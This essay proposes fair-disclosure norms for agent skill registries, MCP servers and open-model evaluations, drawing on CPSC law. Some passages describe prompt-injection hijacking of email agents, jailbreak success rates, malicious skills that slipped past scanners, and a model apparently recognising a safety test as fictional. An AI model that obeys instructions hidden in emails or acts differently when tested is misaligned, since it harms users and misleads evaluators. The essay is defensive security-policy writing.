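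Users can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as modified this way, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A good refusal score therefore shows only how an open model behaves before anyone tampers with it.

For this reason, evaluators should test an open model before its release if they can. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. That left the company little time to change anything, but it could still have responded to a warning about misuse by withholding the weights, which would be impossible after the release.

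The person running a model wants it to resist hijacking. If a public finding shows that it doesn't, they can switch models, restrict what the agent may do or require approval before it sends anything. Such a finding can therefore protect users even if the developer does nothing, whereas a finding that a model readily helps hackers may mainly help them choose which model to download.

An evaluator should withdraw a behavioural finding if the measurement was wrong, for instance because of a bug in the test or a mix-up between two model versions. If a newer model scores better, the evaluator should keep the old result, which still describes the old weights, add the new one, and state which version each covers.

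The same model can also score differently from one assessment to another. CAISI's own assessment gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month gave GLM-5.2 24%. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt recommended by its developer. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, so a low hijacking rate in a simulated office may not hold in a real one. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

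### What a fair finding must specify

A warning about a model file needs the same details as one about a skill, but a finding about a model's behaviour needs a fuller description of the test.

| Detail | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model and version | R1-0528 and V4 Pro are both DeepSeek models, but the figure of "12 times more likely" describes only R1-0528 |
| Where the model ran, and with which filters | A downloaded model may behave differently from the developer's online service |
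| The task, the type of attack and the number of attempts | A model may resist public attacks but fail against tailored ones, and a low rate per attempt can add up |
| Rates and counts, as well as ratios | "12 times more likely" doesn't show how often an attack succeeds |
| Named comparison models, tested under stated conditions | Readers can't check a comparison with unnamed models |
| Date and known limitations | UK AISI, for example, says its setup probably underestimates what open models can do |
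| The evaluator's interests | A government promoting its own industry, like a vendor selling a scanner, has a reason to emphasise some results |

A fair short summary of the DeepSeek evaluation could read, "In CAISI tests published on September 30, 2025, DeepSeek R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models." It should link to the names of those models, the number of requests and the filters on each side. The shorter "DeepSeek is unsafe" would also apply to models that CAISI hadn't tested, including some that DeepSeek hadn't yet built.

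## Norms for naming unsafe components in agent registries

A fair finding about an AI model can take weeks of testing, but a registry that discovers a password stealer has to act within hours. Rules for public naming need to work in both situations. Anyone who wants to name an unsafe component should follow nine norms:

1. Claim only what the evidence shows.
2. Identify the version, the file hash and the date.
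3. Have a person confirm any charge of malice.
4. Contact the publisher first, unless the component is harming users now.
5. Publish the publisher's reply beside the finding.
6. Leave a removal record after a takedown.
7. Send corrections to everyone who received the claim.
8. Disclose commercial interests.
9. Withhold working exploits.

All of these have costs, and some of them conflict.

### What goes into a warning

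Limiting a warning to what the evidence shows protects harmless publishers and makes the warning easier to defend in court, but it may also make the warning easier to ignore. "This skill sends copies of your email to an outside address" sounds less urgent than "this skill is malware", so people who skim alerts may keep the skill. Registries can solve this by putting the urgency into the advice, such as "Remove this skill and change your passwords today", which is hard to misread and implies nothing about anyone's motives.

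Even specialists sometimes overstate a finding when they repeat it. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a guide from a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks, reports that Snyk found both harmful code and harmful instructions in 100% of malicious skills, but the figure in Snyk's study is 91%.

In practice, most people can't use the version, file hash and date in a warning to check whether it applies to their copy. *Skills registry threat models* (2026), an analysis of how registries distribute skills, reports that registries often calculate a hash for each file but never send it to the user's computer, which typically records only the skill's name and version. The name can also mislead, because a stranger may be able to claim it if the registry frees deleted names after a fixed period. These problems are reasons for software to do the checking. An agent program could calculate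 the hashes of its installed skills and compare them with a published list, and a registry could permanently retire any name that has had a malware warning.

Requiring a person to confirm every charge of malice guards against scanners' frequent false alarms. ClawHub's automated review classified 206 skills as malicious, so one person could spend an hour checking each and finish in about five weeks. Registries could rightly object that they lack the staff for a broader rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that registries hold every skill with a critical alert until somebody reviews it. In their audit, 13.4% of skills had such an alert. At that rate, about 9,000 of ClawHub's 67,453 skills would need review, which would take one person more than a year at 15 minutes each. A registry can block downloads before a person confirms a charge of malice, because the message "under review" doesn't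 accuse anyone of a crime.

Disclosing commercial interests helps readers judge a finding, but it may lead some to dismiss accurate warnings because a vendor published them. That would be a loss, since vendors do most of this work. Providing evidence that outsiders can check is a better remedy than hiding the interest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, for example, recommend their own scanner and report that its critical alerts included no false alarms on 100 popular skills. A reader who knows that Snyk makes the scanner may look more closely and notice that a test of 100 skills can't rule out a false-positive rate of almost 3%, which would mean about 2,000 false alarms on ClawHub.

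Withholding working exploits slows attackers down, but it also makes claims harder to test. For *The sorry state of skill distribution*, the security company Trail of Bits built four malicious test skills, used them to get past the scanners of ClawHub, skills.sh and Cisco, and published all four. Three took less than an hour to create, so attackers gained little from the copies, while users learned that a skill can pass a scan and still be malicious. Publishing the fourth is harder to justify, because Trail of Bits needed several hours of trial and error to find wording that fooled the scanners, and attackers can now skip that work. Trail of Bits had sent Cisco improvements to its scanner, but says they don't stop this attack.

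### Hearing the publisher

Contacting the publisher before naming a component can prevent a mistake, as it might have done for Material Theme and MeetingTV. It can also tip off a thief, so the norm doesn't apply when a component is harming users now. OWASP's *Threat Intelligence* page gives four steps for anyone who finds a malicious skill: document it, notify the affected registries, share the details with OWASP and help protect other users. Leaving out the publisher makes sense when a skill steals passwords, but a finder who isn't sure whether a skill is malicious or carelessly written should ask the publisher.

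Publishing a reply beside the finding lets readers compare the two, but attackers can use the reply to mislead them. The publisher of a password stealer could call the warning a false alarm and link to a "clean" copy. A registry can limit replies to plain text without links and publish its own summary of the reply once it has confirmed a theft.

### Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act

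Since the 1970s, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products from cribs to power tools, has had to let manufacturers comment before it names their products. Section 6(b) of its founding law also requires it to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the law's purposes. The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* sets out the current procedure.

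| Step | Time limit | How the CPSC can go faster |
|---|---|---|
| The CPSC sends the manufacturer a summary and invites comments | At least 15 days before publication | It publishes a finding that public health and safety require less notice |
| If the manufacturer calls a document inaccurate and the CPSC disagrees, the CPSC tells the manufacturer when it will publish | At least 5 days' further notice | It publishes the same kind of finding |
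| The manufacturer can ask a federal court to stop publication if the CPSC didn't take reasonable steps | Before the planned date | It can ask for an expedited case, which the court must decide within 30 days |

If the manufacturer asks, the CPSC must include the manufacturer's comments or a summary of them. If the published information is inaccurate or misleading, the CPSC must take reasonable steps to retract it in an equivalent manner.

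The procedure doesn't apply if the CPSC has gone to court over an imminent hazard, if it has reasonable cause to believe the product breaks a safety rule, or if the information concerns a rulemaking or legal proceeding. Companies' reports about defects in their own products get extra protection. The CPSC can normally publish these reports only if it has filed a complaint, accepted a settlement, obtained the company's consent, or found that public health and safety require publication.

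Critics argue that all this delays warnings. *Delay and Secrecy* (Gregg, 2019), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes the case of the Rock 'n Play, an inclined infant sleeper from Fisher-Price. In May 2018 the CPSC warned parents about "inclined sleep products" without naming any, probably because naming one would have triggered section 6(b). The magazine Consumer Reports later obtained data, which the CPSC had released by accident, linking the Rock 'n Play to at least 19 deaths. The CPSC and Fisher-Price named the sleeper the day before the magazine published its article. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of the sleepers within the week, in April 2019.

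Consumer Reports' *Written Comments on Information Disclosure Under Section 6b of the CPSA* (2023) contrasts the CPSC with the federal car-safety agency, which can warn drivers and press publicly for a recall without waiting for the manufacturer's comments. Section 6(b) also creates a lot of work. According to Gregg, the CPSC notified manufacturers of planned disclosures 6,639 times in 2014, almost always by post.

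Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), an unsigned defence on a law firm's website, replies that manufacturers have no veto, that the CPSC can shorten the waiting periods, and that any delay is therefore the agency's fault. It adds that companies report possible defects early because they trust the CPSC not to publish unproven suspicions. It also claims that mistaken government warnings have destroyed the market for some products, though it doesn't name any.

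The text of the law supports the defenders about the veto. The manufacturer has to go to court to press an objection, whereas Gregg suggests that the CPSC has to litigate to overcome one. No judge found the CPSC's information inaccurate in the four court cases Gregg describes. The waiting periods add up to 20 days unless there is a lawsuit, so they also can't explain why the CPSC took about ten months to name the Rock 'n Play. But a procedure with short official time limits can still cause long delays, because a small agency may avoid naming products when every attempt brings paperwork and the risk of a lawsuit.

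The CPSC itself now sides with the defenders. In *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025), the agency dropped proposals to revise its rules and denied that section 6(b) prevents it from disclosing problems with specific products. CPSC (2026) cites a record number of unilateral warnings, which the agency issues on its own authority, as proof that it doesn't work under a "gag rule". The law does seem to leave room for more warnings when the agency's leaders want them, but the number of warnings doesn't show how long the CPSC had known about each hazard. Manufacturers have since asked for more protection. In August 2026, Product Safety Letter reported that their national association wanted the CPSC to follow a formal procedure for determining that a hazard exists before issuing a unilateral warning.

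Agent registries could copy the CPSC's accuracy check, right of reply and equivalent retraction, but its 15-day wait would be dangerous. A password-stealing skill that gains 50 users a day would gain 750 in that time. The CPSC can't remove a product from shops overnight, but a registry can stop all downloads at once without accusing anyone, then take a day to hear the publisher. Existing users remain at risk during that day, so the registry should name the skill immediately when a reviewer has confirmed theft, and publish its reason for not waiting. It should also avoid generic warnings. "Some email skills may be unsafe" wouldn't tell users which skills to avoid, just as the warning on "inclined sleep products" didn't tell parents which products to avoid.

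### Removal records and corrections

A removal record lets past users find out what happened. A vague record can harm honest publishers more than a clear one, though they may worry that any record will hurt their reputation for years. In its guidance for catalogues that copy the official MCP Registry, Model Context Protocol says that a "deleted" status typically means a server broke the rules and might be spam, malware or illegal. A developer who uses that status to retire a harmless server may therefore come under suspicion.

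*Skills registry threat models* describes another way removals hurt innocent publishers. Several registries hide every skill an account owns when they ban it. One false alarm, or one bad release by someone with a stolen password, can therefore take down all of a developer's skills. Registries should decide separately on the version, the skill and the account, and the removal record should list what they removed.

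A registry can't send a correction to everyone who received a claim unless it knows who they are. OWASP recommends a tamper-evident log of everything that publishers add, change or delete. A second log, of who installed what, would make warnings and corrections easy to deliver. But it would reveal which tools each company uses, and a thief could use it as a list of targets. A safer design is for each agent program to regularly download the full list of warnings and withdrawals and compare it with the components on its own computer.

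### Should registries name nothing, or publish everything?

People who work on agent security disagree about how much to publish.

| Source | Approach |
|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Verify who controls each publisher name, remove servers that break the rules, and leave security scanning and ratings to others |
| OWASP | Show each skill's scan status, number of installs and publisher's trust level, and remove malicious skills quickly |
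| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Hold skills with critical alerts until a person reviews them |
| Trail of Bits | Avoid public registries for sensitive work and use small, vetted collections, such as its own |
| Liu and colleagues | Study malicious skills without publishing their authors' names or addresses |
| OpenSSF | Publish the names and versions of malicious packages, and keep withdrawn reports on file |
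| Longpre and co-authors | Send standard reports of flaws in AI models to every developer whose models may have them |

The MCP Registry comes closest to naming only the components it removes. A small team that judges very little will rarely accuse anyone wrongly, but this approach works only if catalogues with more staff add their own warnings to the registry's entries. Staying neutral is also difficult because the registry takes abuse reports as public GitHub issues, so an accusation can appear before any maintainer has examined it.

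ClawHub and skills.sh come closer to publishing every scan result. Researchers needed those results to measure how rarely the scanners agree. But most visitors to a registry aren't researchers, and if they saw only raw results, they would avoid thousands of harmless skills and trust some dangerous ones. At least one scanner had flagged more than half of ClawHub's skills, while all three scanners on skills.sh passed malicious test skills from Trail of Bits.

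A registry can get most of the benefit by releasing the raw scan results as a dataset and showing only reviewed findings prominently on each listing. If it shows an unreviewed scan, "no alerts on November 9" would be more accurate than "pass".

### Case 1: a skill that steals passwords

The components in these four cases are fictional. In the first, a scanner flags trip-notes 1.4.0, a travel skill with 2,000 users. A reviewer runs it with fake passwords and sees it send them to an unknown server.

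The registry should stop downloads before the reviewer starts and name the skill as soon as the test confirms the theft. It should tell the 2,000 users first, through their agent program if possible, because they need to change their passwords. Malware databases, other catalogues and the company hosting the server should hear the same day. The publisher should receive the warning at the same time as the public. A suitable warning would be:

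> trip-notes 1.4.0, which the account farmaps released on November 9, 2026, sends saved passwords to an outside server. We confirmed this in a test on November 10 and have stopped downloads. Remove the skill and change every password saved on your computer. We did not wait for the publisher's reply because users are at risk now. We don't know who added this code, and we are still checking earlier versions.

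The file hash and the server's domain should follow. The registry should also stop the account from publishing anything new. If the account has a long and ordinary history, an intruder may have made the bad release, so its other skills can stay up while a reviewer checks them. The registry should be quicker to take down the skills of an account that appeared last week with 300 nearly identical ones.

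If the publisher appeals, someone who didn't make the original decision should answer within one working day, and downloads should stay blocked in the meantime. The reviewer may have made a mistake, for example if the "unknown server" belongs to a password manager that the skill openly connects to. In that case the registry should restore the skill and tell everyone who received the warning that it has been withdrawn.

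### Case 2: a security skill that one scanner flags

The skill leak-finder searches software for passwords that programmers accidentally left in it. One of three scanners flags it as malicious, and the other two raise no alert.

A single alert from a typical scanner is far too unreliable to justify a public accusation, so at first only the publisher and a reviewer need to know about it. The publisher should receive the full alert, including the file and line that triggered it. If the scanner recognised a known piece of malware, the registry should pause downloads until the reviewer has checked the skill. If the scanner only matched suspicious words, the skill can stay available.

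The reviewer has to check whether the skill's explanation of its behaviour is true. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a script that loads extra code into another program, as an attacker might. The script's description gives a plausible reason, and Cisco's scanner rated the behaviour low or medium risk. But the same scanner accepted a false explanation in one of Trail of Bits' malicious test skills. Running leak-finder with fake passwords and recording whether it sends any of them elsewhere would give better evidence than an explanation.

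User complaints alone shouldn't count as confirmation. *Skills registry threat models* warns that a few accounts can hide any number of skills if a registry limits only each person's active reports and stops counting reports toward that limit once a skill is hidden. A competitor could hide a security skill this way.

If the review takes more than two days, the listing could carry a note such as "One of three automated checks raised an alert because this skill contains example passwords. A person is reviewing it." The note should expire after a week unless a reviewer renews it and gives a reason. The publisher should be able to appeal privately and ask for a second reviewer, who should read the code before seeing the scanner's result. If the skill is harmless, the registry should tell the scanner's maker, or the skill's next version may trigger the same alert.

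### Case 3: a popular MCP server with a silent maintainer

A researcher finds that books-mcp, an accounting server with 30,000 users, lets anyone who can connect to it read files on its owner's computer. The server's only maintainer doesn't answer.

Many maintainers are overloaded, so a lack of response doesn't show that they are careless. Speakers at the CVE Program's July 2026 meeting also described abandoned projects for which it was unclear who should assign a CVE identifier. They recommended concise reports with a demonstration of the flaw, a test and, if possible, a proposed fix. A maintainer with little time may be able to check and release a fix that somebody else has written.

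| Day | What the researcher should do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Send the maintainer a report with a test and a proposed fix |
| 7 | Try another way of reaching the maintainer, inform the registry and the package host, and ask for a CVE identifier |
| 21 | Give the makers of popular agent programs time to prepare a warning |
| 30 | Publish the name, affected versions, effect and a workaround, but no exploit |
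| Any day | Publish immediately if attackers are already using the flaw |

Thirty days is a judgement. Waiting 90 days would make sense if the maintainer were working on a difficult repair, but here nobody is, and users can protect themselves by restricting who can connect. The warning could read:

> Versions 3.2.0 and earlier of books-mcp let anyone who can connect to the server read files on the computer it runs on. There is no official fix. Users can protect themselves by allowing connections only from their own computer or by no longer using the server. The maintainer has not replied to our messages of October 1 and 8, 2026.

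The registry shouldn't claim that the maintainer "refused" to fix the flaw. It should keep the server listed with a warning label, because the server is useful and nobody has accused its maintainer of malice. The official MCP Registry has no such label, so its users would have to rely on the CVE record.

If the researcher wants to publish a repaired copy of the server, someone independent should check it first, since an attacker could announce a real flaw to promote a malicious one. The maintainer can reply or dispute the CVE record at any time. A "disputed" tag is acceptable here because users can take the precaution while the experts argue.

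### Case 4: an open model that is easy to hijack

An evaluator finds that agents built on Heron-30B, an open model, often obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email.

If the developer hasn't released the weights yet, it should hear first and have time to retrain the model or cancel the release. After the release, a long delay would achieve little. A week gives the developer enough time to look for mistakes in the test, such as a missing prompt that it tells users to include. The evaluator should then publish the result and inform the companies that host the model:

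> We sent 300 messages with hidden instructions to email agents built on Heron-30B, version 1.0. The agents obeyed the instructions in 132 of them (44%). Agents built on Egret-20B, version 2.1, obeyed the instructions in 27 of the same 300 messages (9%). We ran both models ourselves on November 12, 2026, without extra filters. We recommend that agents built on this version of Heron not send messages or spend money without your approval.

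The registry should link to this finding from the model's page, but it shouldn't remove the model or label its files as malware. The files are harmless, and the model may be suitable for work where it never reads text from strangers. The evaluator should describe the types of attack but keep the most successful messages private, because they may work on other models. People who have modified Heron-30B need to test their own versions, since further training can make a model easier or harder to hijack.

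The developer can appeal by asking an independent tester to repeat the test with different settings. If a certain filter makes hijacking rarer, both results should stay online, each listed with its settings.

### Which norm should give way

Two of the norms never need to be set aside. An author can disclose a commercial interest in one sentence, and can say what they don't know yet even in the most urgent warning.

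When a component is harming people, speed conflicts with fairness to the publisher. The registry should then warn users without contacting the publisher first, and the publisher can reply afterwards. A person should still confirm malice before the registry alleges it. If no reviewer is available on a Saturday night, the registry can stop downloads and describe the alert without calling anyone a criminal. Waiting until Monday to make that accusation does users very little harm if they already know to remove the skill.

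A researcher who withholds an exploit also withholds some of the evidence that a component is unsafe. While many users are still exposed, the researcher should rely on an independent reviewer's confirmation instead of public evidence. If no reviewer will check the finding, the researcher should publish a narrower claim that outsiders can check without the exploit. Researchers should likewise give the address of a server that exposes stolen passwords only to security companies, even though publishing it would let past users search their records for it.

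A developer whom a registry has cleared of a false charge will want every trace of it removed, but importers still need the withdrawal notice. The registry should keep the withdrawn entry in the list that programs download and remove it from the developer's public profile. If a customer asks about the charge, the developer can ask the registry for a dated statement that the accusation was false.
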